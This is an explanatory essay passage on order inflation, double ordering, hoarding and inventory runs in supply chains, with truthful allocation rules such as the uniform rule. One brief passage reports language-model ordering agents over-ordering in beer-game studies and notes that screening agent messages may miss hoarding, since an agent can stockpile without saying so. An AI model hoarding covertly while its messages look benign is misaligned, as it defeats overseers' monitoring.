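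So the supplier acted as if a month of wasted work were twice as bad as a month's delay, and a month of storage three times as bad. By the newsvendor formula, a supplier with these costs would start late enough to miss its delivery date at least three quarters of the time (h / (g + h)), even with no risk of cancellation. It would usually miss by only a little, since the average delay in the model is under half a month. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the supplier largely ignored the forecasts.

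Cohen and colleagues assumed that the supplier was minimizing its costs. They also had to infer when it started work from when it finished, because it had kept no record of its starting dates. If the supplier started late for a reason other than cost, such as poor scheduling, their method would still produce a high estimate for the cost of being early. The three-to-one ratio is best read as a measure of the supplier's caution, not of its actual storage bills.

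A cancellation rate of 30 percent doesn't prove that the buyer inflated its forecasts, either. A chip maker that has a 70 percent chance of needing each of ten machines can place ten soft orders in good faith and will cancel three of them on average. The supplier needs to know that probability, but the chip maker can only place a soft order or not place one. The chip maker in the study seems to have recognized the problem, because after seeing the results it began a project to forecast ranges instead of single figures.

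### A prisoner's dilemma played over and over

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) compares the relationship between a buyer and its supplier to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The buyer can forecast truthfully or inflate the forecast, and the supplier can trust the forecast or wait for a firm order. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the buyer's listed first.

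| | Supplier trusts the forecast | Supplier waits for a firm order |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer forecasts truthfully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Buyer inflates its forecast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier trusts the forecast, the buyer gains by inflating it, because this secures spare capacity at the supplier's expense. If the supplier waits, the buyer's machines arrive late even when its forecast is truthful. The supplier avoids the risk of cancellation by waiting, and it has little to lose because a buyer can hardly ever prove that a delay was the supplier's fault. If the game is played only once, the buyer inflates its forecast and the supplier ignores it.

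But the same companies deal with each other repeatedly, which can change the outcome. Suppose that after one inflated forecast the two sides never cooperate again. With the payoffs above, a buyer that inflates its forecast gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 points in every later round. The buyer then does better by being honest if each round has more than a one in three chance of being followed by another. A milder strategy is tit for tat, in which each side does whatever the other did in the previous round.

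To look for this pattern, Terwiesch and colleagues collected 3,031 orders that one of the world's largest chip makers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The chip maker turned 53 percent of its soft orders into firm ones and cancelled the rest. Each machine had only one possible supplier, so the orders were not duplicates. The researchers estimated how the chance of cancellation and the delivery time depended on the buyer and supplier's recent history, controlling for the machine's price and type, the requested delivery time and the state of the market.

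Suppliers took longer to deliver to a buyer that had recently cancelled more of its orders with them. The effect was far stronger in an upturn, when a supplier has other customers for its capacity.

| Market | Estimated delay with no recent cancellations | With 45% recently cancelled | Increase per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downturn | 7.6 days | 14.1 days | 0.14 days |
| Upturn | 19.5 days | 91.2 days | 1.59 days |

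The figures in the middle columns seem to be total delays, although Terwiesch and colleagues introduce them as the effect of each additional percentage point of cancellations. That description can't be right, because a 45 percent cancellation rate would then delay a machine by more than two years in an upturn. Their summary figure of 1.59 days per point is also the slope between the two upturn figures, as it would be if those were total delays.

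The buyer retaliated too, by cancelling more orders from suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues report that a week's lateness raised the likelihood of later cancellations by 19 percentage points, but they seem to have misread their own estimate. The figure is a coefficient of 0.190 in a logit model, so it applies to the odds and not directly to the probability. From the average cancellation rate of 47 percent, a week's lateness would raise the rate to about 52 percent.

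The pattern fits tit for tat, but it has other possible explanations. A buyer may cancel a late machine because it has managed without it. A supplier with an unreliable production line might deliver late and lose orders for that reason alone. The data also extend into the chip industry's slump of 2001, when a chip maker would have cancelled many orders it had placed honestly. These explanations account less well for the difference between upturns and downturns, which is what one would expect if suppliers choose whom to serve first.

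### When nobody believes an honest forecast

The suppliers' caution also hurts honest buyers, because suppliers can't tell a buyer that revises its orders often from one that never meant them. A chip maker that moves a delivery date because it has learned something new about demand is sharing better information. But Terwiesch and colleagues found that moving a soft order's date by a month added about a quarter of a month to its expected delivery time. A one-month rise in the average change across a supplier's recent soft orders also added 0.16 months to the expected delivery time of the next one.

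One requester's reputation can also affect another's. In the company that Cohen and colleagues studied, each factory made its own forecasts, but the supplier treated them all as one customer. A factory that inflated its forecast kept the benefit but shared the loss of credibility with the other factories. By Terwiesch and colleagues' figures for the upturn, a factory that never cancelled an order could wait about 72 days longer because the company as a whole had recently cancelled 45 percent of its orders with that supplier.

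An honest buyer in this position must either inflate its forecast or receive too little. If the supplier assumes that every forecast is 50 percent too high and plans for two thirds of it, a buyer that needs 60 machines gets only 40 if it forecasts 60, and has to forecast 90 to get 60. Once suppliers routinely discount forecasts, buyers inflate them partly to protect themselves, and this inflation makes the discount correct.

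The supplier may be right to be sceptical. Cohen and colleagues describe how Boeing struggled to increase production of its 747 in 1997, apparently because suppliers did not believe its optimistic forecast and could not fill its large orders. A year later the Asian financial crisis had reduced demand for aircraft, and the suppliers would have lost money by believing Boeing, even if its forecast was sincere.

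### Trust in the laboratory

Theory gives a bleaker prediction than the one in the table. If forecasts cost nothing and don't commit the buyer to anything, they carry no information in equilibrium. Suppose a supplier built more capacity whenever the buyer's forecast was higher. A buyer that never pays for unused capacity would always send the highest forecast, whatever it expected, so the supplier would learn nothing from the forecast and would ignore it.

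Özer, Zheng and Chen tested this prediction in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011). One participant played a buyer with private information about demand and sent a free, non-binding forecast to another, who played the supplier and decided how much capacity to build. Buyers inflated their forecasts but sent higher ones when they expected higher demand, and suppliers built more capacity in response. This happened even when the two players could not build a reputation with each other. Özer and colleagues explain this by adding trust to the standard model, so that buyers find it unpleasant to deceive and suppliers give the forecast some weight.

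The equipment data are partly consistent with this, because suppliers reacted to the buyer's record, which suggests that they had been giving its forecasts some weight. A supplier that ignored forecasts entirely would have had no trust to withdraw after a cancellation. The experiments leave out some of the business pressures to inflate forecasts. A student who plays a buyer answers for a single forecast, while a purchasing manager may have to explain an idle factory. The laboratory result is good evidence that free forecasts can carry information between strangers, but it is a poor guide to how much trust exists in an industry where a large buyer cancelled 30 percent of its soft orders in one study and 47 percent in the other.

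### Double ordering in the memory shortage of 2026

The current memory shortage has the conditions for both duplicate orders and inflated forecasts: long waits, several suppliers of similar chips, and buyers who fear running out. The shortage is also real. Suppliers' average stocks of DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and phones, fell from 13 to 17 weeks' worth in late 2024 to between two and four weeks' worth in October 2025, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Duplicate orders alone can't have caused this drop, because a cancelled order doesn't reduce a supplier's stock. Customers may have stockpiled some of the chips they bought, however.

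People in the industry suspect that double ordering has inflated recorded demand. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chip maker SMIC, said that double ordering had noticeably increased in every severe memory shortage he had seen, according to Thairath Online. He compared it to travellers who find one airline full and book with another, so that total bookings rise although no more people are travelling. Zhao has seen five earlier memory booms, and his company would gain little by casting doubt on demand for chips. But this is his impression, without a figure for how many orders are duplicates.

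The memory makers have acted on the same suspicion. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have been asking buyers who their end customers are, how much they need and whether the demand is real, an executive at a server supplier told Nikkei Asia, according to 3DTested. The executive said they ask because "some people will overbook or stockpile more than they need" at such times. Sourceability, a component distributor, quotes TrendForce making a similar point.

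Asking for the end customer's name is a sensible way to catch duplicate orders. Armony and Plambeck point out that a manufacturer that knows its end customers can match orders that the same customer placed at about the same time. In the example with 200 real customers a week, counting each customer once would lower the demand estimate from 400 to 200. Names are much less useful when a buyer places a single order and exaggerates its size. They are also useful only to a company that can see all of the orders. If a buyer orders the same chips from Samsung and Micron, each company sees one genuine customer name and no duplicate.

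Much of the remaining commentary comes from companies with something to sell. In July, before the worst of the shortage, Evertiq (2025) published an appeal from the memory supplier Intelligent Memory for customers to stop inflating their orders. It describes buyers who gamble on whether they have inflated an order "enough to end up with just the amount you need". This is order inflation rather than double ordering. The piece argues a position rather than reporting a survey, and the company would benefit from steadier orders.

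Rand Technology, another vendor, takes the opposite view of the present boom. It accepts that customers over-ordered in 2021 and 2022 and that this phantom demand then disappeared, but argues that this could only happen because the demand was optional. In its view, the large cloud companies buying memory in 2026 need it for data centres, so their orders should hold. But a company whose data centre would sit idle without the chips has much more reason to join two queues than one that could do without them. Its orders can therefore add up to twice what it really needs.

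A better reason to expect fewer phantom orders is that some buyers may no longer be able to cancel freely. Herbst reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. If those agreements oblige customers to buy, surplus orders become expensive. Counterpoint Research nevertheless lists double ordering among the risks in its analysis of these agreements. A buyer that signs with two suppliers because it expects one to fall short could end up committed to both.

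Measured cancellations would show whether customers had placed duplicate orders, but they are hard to get during a shortage. Customers cancel duplicates when one of their orders arrives, and the chief executive of Team Group does not expect supply to catch up with demand before the second half of 2028. Until then, most duplicates would stay in the backlog, indistinguishable from other orders. A cut in orders also would not always mean that some had been duplicates. For example, Apple has reportedly reduced its component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro after raising the phone's starting price by $100, which looks like an ordinary response to lower expected sales.

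Memory makers therefore have to decide how much to build without knowing how much of the demand is real. New capacity takes at least two years to build, and one memory executive told Reuters in late 2025 that manufacturers were wary of adding capacity that would sit idle if demand passed. The equipment supplier faces the same problem when deciding whether to start work on a soft order. If the orders are genuine but manufacturers discount them, buyers who ordered only what they needed will wait longer for their chips.

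## Hoarding when a shortage is expected

A buyer is *hoarding* when it orders more than it currently needs, and wants to receive the full order, because it doubts future supply. For example, if a company uses 1,000 memory chips a month and fears that its supplier will have none next month, it might order 2,000, use half and store the rest.

The order is excessive, because the company would order only 1,000 chips if it were sure of next month's delivery, but it isn't false, because the company wants all 2,000 now. To tell hoarding from order inflation, an allocator could offer to deliver the whole order today, letting the buyer turn down any part without charge but making it pay for the rest. A company that ordered 2,000 in the hope of getting 1,000 would turn down half, while a hoarder would take everything. Such an offer to the state that asked FEMA for 6 million masks would have shown whether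 the state had inflated its request, but not whether it meant to use the masks or store them.

The offer has to come while future supply is still uncertain. Once a shortage ends, a hoarder no longer has a reason to store chips and will cancel its surplus orders too. Widespread cancellations after a shortage therefore don't prove that the orders were false when buyers placed them.

### Seventy-three supermarkets and one warehouse

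The best field evidence of hoarding comes from a supply chain in which stores gain nothing by inflating an order. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses daily records from 73 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain, supplied by one warehouse in Shanghai. The records cover 3,251 products (counting the same item in two stores as two products) over 1,370 days from April 2011 to December 2014. About 14 months of orders and shipments are missing because of a lost Excel file.

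The warehouse fills orders in the sequence it receives them, and nearly always in full or not at all. A store that wants 24 bottles of shampoo and orders 48 will almost certainly get either 48 or none, so it has no reason to exaggerate, but it does have a reason to order early. The warehouse filled only 36 percent of orders for an item when its stock was in the lowest tenth of its usual range, compared with 95 percent when stock was higher. Half of the periods when it was more likely to refuse an order than fill it lasted at least five days.

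Store employees can see a warehouse shortage coming. Each morning a computer recommends an order for every product without taking the warehouse's stock into account. An employee then looks at a spreadsheet that shows this stock and changes about a tenth of the recommendations. These employees earn a bonus that depends partly on how often their own products run out, but not on whether other stores run out.

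On a given day, a store had a 9.6 percent chance of ordering a product when the warehouse was reasonably well stocked and a 12.8 percent chance when warehouse stock was in its lowest tenth. Stores therefore ordered about a third more often when they should have held back to leave stock for the others. Of the 61 stores with enough data to judge, 60 showed this pattern.

This could have causes other than hoarding. Stores might order more before a holiday because they expect more customers, and those orders would also drain the warehouse. They might also order more because they expect prices to rise. *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* found that American households bought extra rice during the 2008 rice crisis because shops were slow to raise their prices, and it rejects panic or precaution as the motive. A supermarket might also repeat an order that the warehouse failed to fill the day before.

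Bray and colleagues tried to rule these out with 16 regressions that all control for the store's own stock. Different versions also control for sales and prices in the previous week, for sales and prices in the following week (a stand-in for what the store expected), and for lasting differences between stores, items and months. To deal with repeated orders, the researchers left out any day on which the store had also ordered the day before. In all 16 versions, stores were 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points less likely to order when the warehouse's stock was in any of the nine higher tenths than when it was in the lowest tenth.

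The effect was also larger for items that the warehouse ran short of more often. It was 5 to 7 points for the most heavily rationed quarter of items and at most 1.4 points for the least rationed. This fits with stores trying to avoid shortages, although some of the causation may run the other way, since stores that rush to order an item help empty the warehouse.

Bray and colleagues also interviewed two store managers. Both said their staff ordered in response to low warehouse stock, and neither could think of another reason for the pattern. They spoke freely because they saw nothing antisocial in the practice and thought it would be negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock. Two interviews in 2017 are weak evidence for a pattern that ended in 2014, but they fit the statistics.

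Earlier researchers had mostly relied on anecdotes, and Bray and colleagues call their results the first hard evidence of ration gaming, their term for shortage gaming. Their evidence comes from a single company, however, and they note that Lai, in a 2005 study, looked for gaming in a Spanish supermarket and concluded that it was unlikely to be significant there.

### How an inventory run starts

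Bray and colleagues call this kind of rush an *inventory run*. In their model, many stores sell a product that will go out of fashion at some unknown time. The warehouse will get no more of the product, but delivers instantly while it has stock. Each store knows how much the warehouse has left, but not how much the other stores hold.

Suppose there are 100 stores and each expects four more customers on average before the product goes out of fashion. The model implies that a store's chance of getting at least k more customers is 0.8^k. As before, a lost sale costs p = 3 and a leftover unit costs h = 1. A store that had to live off its own stock should keep adding units as long as

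0.8^k ≥ h / (p + h) = 0.25

This holds up to k = 6, so the store would want six units. But while the warehouse is well stocked, the store needs only one unit on the shelf, because it can replace that unit as soon as it sells.

Each of the 100 stores needs five more units to go from one to six, so together they need 500. As the warehouse's stock falls, a store can safely wait while more than 500 units remain, because there will be enough even if every store stocks up. Below 500, at least one store would miss out. In equilibrium, every store therefore orders five units when the stock reaches 500, which suddenly empties the warehouse.

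All of these orders are truthful. Filling orders in sequence removes a store's reason to misstate how much it wants today, but how much it wants today depends on how much it expects to be able to get tomorrow. Changing the sequence wouldn't help either, because in the model every store gets its six units whichever one comes first.

Bray and colleagues compare the warehouse to a bank, where leaving money in makes sense only while the bank can pay. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) describes how depositors who expect others to withdraw their money will do the same, because banks pay whoever comes first. This can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. The warehouse in the example also empties, even though it had 500 units left and customers were likely to want only about 400 more.

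An inventory run leaves the goods intact but scatters them among stores, which makes them less valuable. A unit in the warehouse can go to whichever store needs it, but once it is on a shelf it can serve only that store's customers. Suppose two stores each face demand for either two or six units, independently and with equal probability. If each holds four, they lose two sales between them on average. If they share eight units in a warehouse, they lose only one, because a slow week at one store frees stock for a busy week at the other. Shelf space is also more expensive than warehouse space.

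The real stores reacted much less strongly than those in the model. Even when warehouse stock was low, they ordered a given product on only about one day in eight. To estimate how much the runs had increased the bullwhip effect, Bray and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to the data and simulated stores that could not see the warehouse's stock. They found an increase of 6 to 19 percent, depending on the measure. The increase was larger for orders than for shipments, because the warehouse could not fill many of the extra orders. It was also larger for all stores together than for one store at a time, because a low stock figure prompts them all to order at once. Most of the bullwhip effect in this chain came from stores ordering in fixed batches.

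### Prudent for each store, costly for all

In the 100-store example, a store's expected cost from the moment the warehouse reaches 500 units depends on what the others do:

| What the stores do | Expected cost per store |
|---|---|
| All keep one unit each until the warehouse is empty | 3.5 |
| All stock up to six units at once | 6.2 |
| One stays out of the run and gets nothing more | 9.8 (for that store) |

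These figures exclude the cost of goods still in the warehouse when the product goes out of fashion. If those goods cost as much as leftovers on a shelf, the first figure would be 5.7, still less than the cost of a run.

All the stores would be better off if they held back, but an agreement to hold back would be hard to keep. As the warehouse ran down, any store could gain by taking five extra units just before the end. The others would expect this and want to take theirs slightly earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until the run starts at 500. The managers in Shanghai were right that ignoring the warehouse's stock would be negligent, given what the other stores were doing, but the company would have earned more if every store had ignored it.

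In a cartoon from the Second World War, a store manager confronts a shopper who is buying dozens of cans despite rationing. The shopper replies, "I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here!" This is a fair description of an inventory run, and the same excuse would work equally well for every other shopper.

Observers often can't tell whether a particular person who hoards is taking a sensible precaution or overreacting out of anxiety. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, quotes a newspaper report on the petrol shortage in the northeastern United States after Superstorm Sandy in 2012. One driver waited in a half-mile queue with his tank already three-quarters full, because he didn't know how long the shortage would last. Sterman argues that the difference between precaution and anxiety matters for policy. A limit on purchases should ease the shortage if drivers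 are calculating, but if they are frightened, it may convince them that the shortage is serious and bring more of them into the queue.

### Over-ordering with no rivals

Experiments with the beer game show that some people hoard even when it makes no sense. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012) removed every reason to hoard that they could think of. Customers bought exactly four cases a week, and all the players knew this. Each supplier had only one customer, so nobody could lose stock to a rival, and the factory could produce any amount. There would have been no problems if everyone had ordered four cases a week.

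Even so, 72 percent of players ordered something other than four cases before anything had happened to give them a reason, and about three quarters of those players ordered more. Some said afterwards that they wanted a reserve in case their teammates ordered badly. But the game starts with no spare stock, so a player can build a reserve only by ordering more than the supplier expects. This leaves the supplier short, so it orders more and passes the shortage on to its own supplier.

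Distrust of teammates can't be the whole explanation. When Croson and colleagues announced the best ordering rule to everyone and replaced the other three players with computers that followed it, 69 percent of the human players still ordered something other than four cases, though nothing had prompted them to. However, their orders varied less overall than those of players in the same position in the original game.

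Giving every player 12 cases at the start cut the median cost for a team from $9,151 to $1,890, even though the extra stock costs money to hold. This was apparently because players with spare stock had less reason to react to small disturbances. These figures exclude a few extreme teams. With them included, the fall is about as large in proportion, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

Dogan and Sterman, in *When Less Leads to More*, examined 240 players in games with the same constant demand, one of whom ordered 40,000 cases in one week. They suspected a feedback loop behind such extreme orders. A player who wants four cases a week and expects a four-week wait keeps 16 on order. If deliveries slow down and the player starts to expect an eight-week wait, the target rises to 32, and the additional orders slow deliveries further.

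Across all players, a decision rule with this loop fitted no better than a simpler one. It fitted much better for 11 players whom the simpler rule had described badly. Some improvement was to be expected, because Dogan and Sterman chose these players for that poor fit and then tried several rules that were more flexible.

Using a more general rule, the later paper *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* (Sterman and Dogan, 2015) found significant hoarding and phantom ordering in 20 percent of participants. When deliveries faltered, these players raised both their target stock and their orders, which reduced their own earnings. Sterman reports in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* that 22 percent placed orders more than 25 times larger than customer demand. Orders that large would probably fail the test for hoarding, since hardly anyone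 who ordered 40,000 cases would have accepted them all.

Sterman and Dogan speculate that hoarding is an evolved response to scarcity that stress can trigger. Their experiment shows that some people over-order without an incentive, but it can't show that stress is the reason. Habits from real markets, where buyers do have rivals, might produce the same behaviour.

Language models have also played the beer game. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that, like people, they don't fully count orders still on their way, and that one research team capped their budgets to prevent panicky over-ordering. *MANGO Arena* (2026) put three language models through a simulated supply disruption and screened their messages for signs of hoarding. The screen flagged 5 of 864 messages, and all 5 were benign. This is only weak evidence that the agents weren't hoarding,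 because an agent can stockpile without mentioning it.

### Letting requesters see the stock

Since a truthful rule does not prevent hoarding, Bray and colleagues suggest hiding the warehouse's stock from the stores, so that they can't all react to the same low figure. The chain would gain roughly the estimated 6 to 19 percent from this, but the estimate assumes that stores would go on believing that the warehouse fills orders at its long-run average rate. Real stores would notice when it stopped filling them. Because many shortages last for days, one refused order is a useful warning, and hiding the stock might delay a run more often than it prevents one.

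In other settings, more information helps. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, let beer-game players see stock levels along the whole chain, which reduced the swings in orders but didn't eliminate them. Suppliers could see their customers' stocks falling and prepare for larger orders. The players also had no rivals for the same stock, so a low figure upstream gave them no reason to try to order before someone else did. In the supermarket chain, 73 stores saw the same number, and each knew that the others could see it.

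Reassurance is a poor substitute for figures on the remaining supply. During the British fuel shortage of 2021, a junior minister said on the radio, "There is no need for people to go out and panic buy." Fortune (2021) cites this as an example of unclear messaging. A driver who hears it learns that the government is worried about other drivers panic buying, but not how much fuel is left.

Accurate stock figures can prevent a run or start one, depending on how much stock there is. In the 100-store example, a report of 800 units gives every store good reason to wait, while a report of 500 starts the run. The allocator can't avoid this by publishing figures only when they are reassuring, because stores would soon learn that no report means low stock.

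## Allocation rules that make truthful requests optimal without payments

During a shortage, an allocator can choose a rule under which a requester gains nothing by misstating its need. One such rule is the uniform rule, which caps every share at the same amount. With 90 units for needs of 20, 40 and 60, the cap is 35 and the shares are 20, 35 and 35.

The smallest requester already gets exactly what it wants. The largest wants 60 units and gets 35. Ordering more won't help, because any order above 35 still brings it 35, and ordering less than 35 would reduce its share. The middle requester, which is 5 units short, is in the same position.

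The table shows how much the largest requester receives at different order sizes when the other two honestly order 20 and 40. Under the priority order, the allocator serves the largest requester last.

| Order | Uniform | Priority order | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 (its need) | 35 | 30 | 45 |
| 120 | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| 600 | 35 | 30 | 82 |

The argument works for any number of requesters. The most that a requester can get, b, depends only on the others' orders, and the requester receives b or its own order, whichever is smaller. A requester that needs no more than b gets exactly what it needs by ordering honestly. One that needs more than b gets b by ordering honestly, still gets b if it orders more, and gets less if it orders below b. So a requester can never do better than by ordering honestly, whatever the others order. In the example, b is 30 for the smallest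 requester and 35 for the other two.

Under a priority order, b is whatever the requesters higher on the list have left. The largest requester can have up to the 30 units that remain, so it may as well ask for 60. This holds only if the allocator sets the list without looking at the orders. If it always served the smallest order first, the largest requester could order 39, go ahead of the one that ordered 40, and receive 39 units instead of 30.

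The proportional rule sets no such limit, which is why it invites inflated orders.

### Why equal treatment leaves only one rule

The uniform rule and the priority order are both efficient and make truthful requests optimal, but shares under the priority order depend on who comes first. Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only rule with both properties that is also anonymous, meaning that shares depend on preferences and not on names.

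His proof starts by showing that under any truthful and efficient rule, the others' reports set a range of possible shares for each requester, and each requester receives the amount in its range closest to its best amount. In a shortage, only the top of the range matters. Under anonymity, requesters who face the same reports from others have the same range.

These facts determine the shares in the example. If all three requesters want all 90 units, nothing distinguishes them, so each gets 30. The top of the range must therefore be 30 for a requester whose two rivals want everything. If one requester needs only 20, which is within its range, it gets 20 and the other two split the remaining 70 equally. The top of the range is therefore 35 for a requester with one rival that needs 20 and another that wants everything. If one of these two needs only 40, it still gets 35, the top of its range,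 which leaves 35 for the last requester whether it needs 60 units or all 90.

All three conditions are necessary. An equal split is truthful and anonymous but inefficient. The proportional rule is efficient and anonymous but not truthful, and a priority order is truthful and efficient but not anonymous.

Sprumont also shows that the uniform rule is still the only one that qualifies if anonymity is replaced by the requirement that nobody prefer someone else's share to its own. The uniform rule meets this requirement because a requester held to the cap gets the largest share anyone receives, and everyone else gets exactly the amount it wants. Under the priority order that starts with the smallest need, the largest requester gets 30 units and would prefer the middle requester's 40.

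His theorem also covers the opposite problem, in which people want less in total than has to be shared out. A chip maker can keep spare stock, but a group that has agreed to do 150 hours of work must divide all 150 among its members. If its three members would like to work 20, 40 and 60 hours, the uniform rule sets a common minimum instead of a cap. The minimum is 45 hours, so they work 45, 45 and 60. The member who prefers 20 hours would gain nothing by claiming to want no work, because the minimum would still be 45.

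### Guaranteed shares for unequal requesters

An allocator may have good reason to treat requesters unequally. One hospital may have paid for part of the stockpile, or one customer may have a contract that promises it a minimum. In *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules*, Barberà, Jackson and Neme (1997) worked out how unequally an allocator can treat requesters without giving them a reason to lie.

They replace anonymity with a weaker condition, *replacement monotonicity*. If a requester raises its own share by changing its report, the change can't raise anyone else's share. A requester also can't move units between two others while its own share stays the same.

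The rules that are truthful, efficient and replacement monotonic are exactly the *sequential allotment rules*. Each requester starts with a guaranteed amount, and in a shortage the guarantees add up to the supply. Any requester that needs no more than its guarantee takes what it needs and leaves. The allocator adds the unused units to the guarantees of those who remain, and repeats this until every remaining requester needs more than its guarantee. These requesters then receive their current guarantees. A second set of starting amounts applies when supply exceeds total need and the allocator has to hand out all of it.

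The rules differ in the starting guarantees and in who gets the unused units:

| Starting guarantees | Unused units go to | Final shares for needs of 20, 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | everyone remaining, equally | 20, 35, 35 |
| 90, 0, 0 | the next on the list | 20, 40, 30 |
| 30, 10, 50 | everyone remaining, equally | 20, 15, 55 |

The top row is the uniform rule and the middle row is a priority order. In the bottom row, the largest requester has a contract for 50 units. The smallest requester takes 20 of its guaranteed 30 units, and the remaining 10 raise the other guarantees to 15 and 55.

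The allocator has a lot of freedom, but it can't let the size of an unmet order affect the result. A requester that asks for more than its guarantee must get the same amount however much more it asks for. Guarantees based on past orders would also give requesters a reason to misreport over time, because each order would help set a later guarantee.

A requester may not realise that honesty is its best policy under the uniform rule, because it would have to check that lying never helps, whatever the others order. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if the allocator can run it as a series of simple choices, in which the worst outcome that can follow an honest choice is at least as good as the best that can follow a dishonest one. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, show how to do this for every sequential allotment rule when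 the goods come in whole units. In many other allocation problems, few truthful rules meet this stricter standard.

In one such procedure, a supplier that can keep its leftovers tells each requester how much it is currently guaranteed. The requester can take any amount up to that guarantee and leave, or it can wait, and its guarantee will never fall. A requester that needs 20 units and is guaranteed 30 can't do better than taking 20 immediately. One that needs 60 and is guaranteed 30 should wait, since it will get at least 30 by waiting and at most 30 by leaving. Neither requester has to consider what the others will do.

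### Requesters who arrive one after another

Under the uniform rule, the allocator can't set the cap until it has heard from every requester. A charity that drives supplies from one hospital to the next can't wait that long, because it has to decide on each delivery as it goes. Salamat and colleagues work out which rules are truthful for a planner in this position. The planner announces a rule to each requester on arrival, hears its report, and hands over an amount that it can't take back. A requester that needs d units values an allocation of x at

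min(x, d) − α × max(x − d, 0)

Each useful unit is worth 1, and each surplus unit costs the requester α.

Their first theorem shows that every truthful rule works as a menu. The planner fixes a set of attainable amounts, and each requester gets the one it would like best if its report were true. A requester can't gain by lying, because a false report can only bring it another amount from the same menu. Conversely, if an honest requester ever received an amount it liked less than another attainable one, it would gain by sending the report that leads to the other amount. The theorem does not depend on the planner's goal, so it applies whether the planner cares about fairness or total benefit.

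The earlier rules fit the same description once the other reports are fixed. The largest requester can get any amount from 0 to 35 under the uniform rule, but only 30 under an equal split. The proportional rule fails because its menu includes 60 units, but an honest requester gets only 45.

A menu can have gaps. Suppose the planner will hand out 20 units or 40 but nothing in between, and a requester needs 30. Let v be the amount below the gap and u the amount above it. Taking v is worth v to the requester. Taking u is worth d − α(u − d), because it uses d units and has u − d left over. The two are equal when

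d = (v + αu) / (1 + α)

With α = 1 this switching point is 30, halfway across the gap. With α = 3 it is (20 + 120)/4 = 35, so a requester that needs 34 takes 20 units, because with the larger amount its loss of 18 from 6 surplus units would exceed its gain of 14 from the extra useful ones. When the loss per surplus unit is larger, more of the requesters inside the gap choose the smaller amount.

The simplest menu offers every amount from zero up to a cap, so each requester gets what it needs up to that cap. For the last requester on the route, the best cap is whatever the planner has left. For the first of two requesters, Salamat and colleagues prove that a cap is best as long as α is no higher than a threshold that depends on how likely different needs are. They assume that the planner wants to maximize the smaller of the fraction of need it meets now and the fraction it expects to meet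 later. The threshold equals 1 if, within the range the planner could supply, larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones.

The threshold exists because a gap wastes stock. Every requester whose need lies between the switching point and u receives more than it needs. This range makes up 1/(1 + α) of the gap, which is half when α = 1 but only an eleventh when α = 10.

When surplus harms the requester that much, a menu with a gap can do better than a cap. In Salamat and colleagues' example, α is 10 and the planner has 450 units, if we take the largest possible need to be 1,000. The first requester typically needs either around 150 units or around 500, and the second usually needs most of 1,000. The best cap is about 169, which gives an expected minimum of about 35 percent. A menu of anything up to 71 units, or exactly 176, raises this to about 37 percent. Under this menu, a requester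 switches from 71 to 176 when its need reaches just under 167. One that needs 150 therefore receives 71, instead of the full 150 it would get under the cap, and this leaves more for the next requester, which is likely to be much worse off.

Two percentage points may not justify a rule that is harder to explain and depends on knowing α. The planner also needs to know how likely different needs are, although choosing a good cap requires this too. Salamat and colleagues' result on caps covers only two requesters and does not extend directly to longer routes.

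Their simulations suggest that adopting some truthful rule matters more than finding the perfect menu. Under moderate scarcity, a planner who ignored strategic reporting lost up to 36.4 percentage points on average. Replacing the naive rule with the best truthful one gained 12.0 points on average when needs varied little between requesters and surplus carried a small penalty (α = 0.1). The gain was 7.9 points when needs varied a lot, and 8.5 points when surplus also carried a large penalty (α = 5).

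Salamat and colleagues conclude that insisting on truthful reports hurts the planner less than ignoring lies. A truthful rule is still inefficient, because it often has to give requesters more than they need, which leaves less for those who come later. Subtracting 12.0 from 36.4 doesn't measure this inefficiency, because the losses are averages at particular levels of supply, while the gains also cover scenarios in which supply was so plentiful or so scarce that there was little to recover.

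### What truthfulness costs

A rule that makes requesters honest does not necessarily allocate stock where it is most valuable. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere prove that no truth-inducing rule maximizes the retailers' total profit.

The three-requester example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the requesters are shops with the newsvendor's costs from earlier (p = 3 and h = 1), and each one's demand is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. For a shop that needs n units, being s units short then adds 1.5s²/n to its expected cost. With honest orders, the total added cost under each rule is:

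| Rule | Units short | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5, 10, 15 | 11.3 |
| Linear | 10, 10, 10 | 13.8 |
| Uniform | 0, 5, 25 | 16.6 |
| Priority order, smallest need first | 0, 0, 30 | 22.5 |

The proportional rule gives the lowest total added cost of any division of the 90 units, because a large shop can absorb a given shortfall more easily than a small one. This holds only if the shops order honestly. If each shop inflates its order to the limit of 90 units, the shares and the added cost are the same as under the uniform rule.

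Under these rules, the allocator also can't learn how urgent a need is by asking. In his proof, Sprumont shows that a truthful, efficient and anonymous rule gives the same share to two requesters who have the same best amount and face the same reports from others. A hospital that will lose patients if it is 25 units short therefore gets no more than one that would have to postpone some routine operations. If the allocator can observe urgency for itself, it may build that into the starting guarantees.

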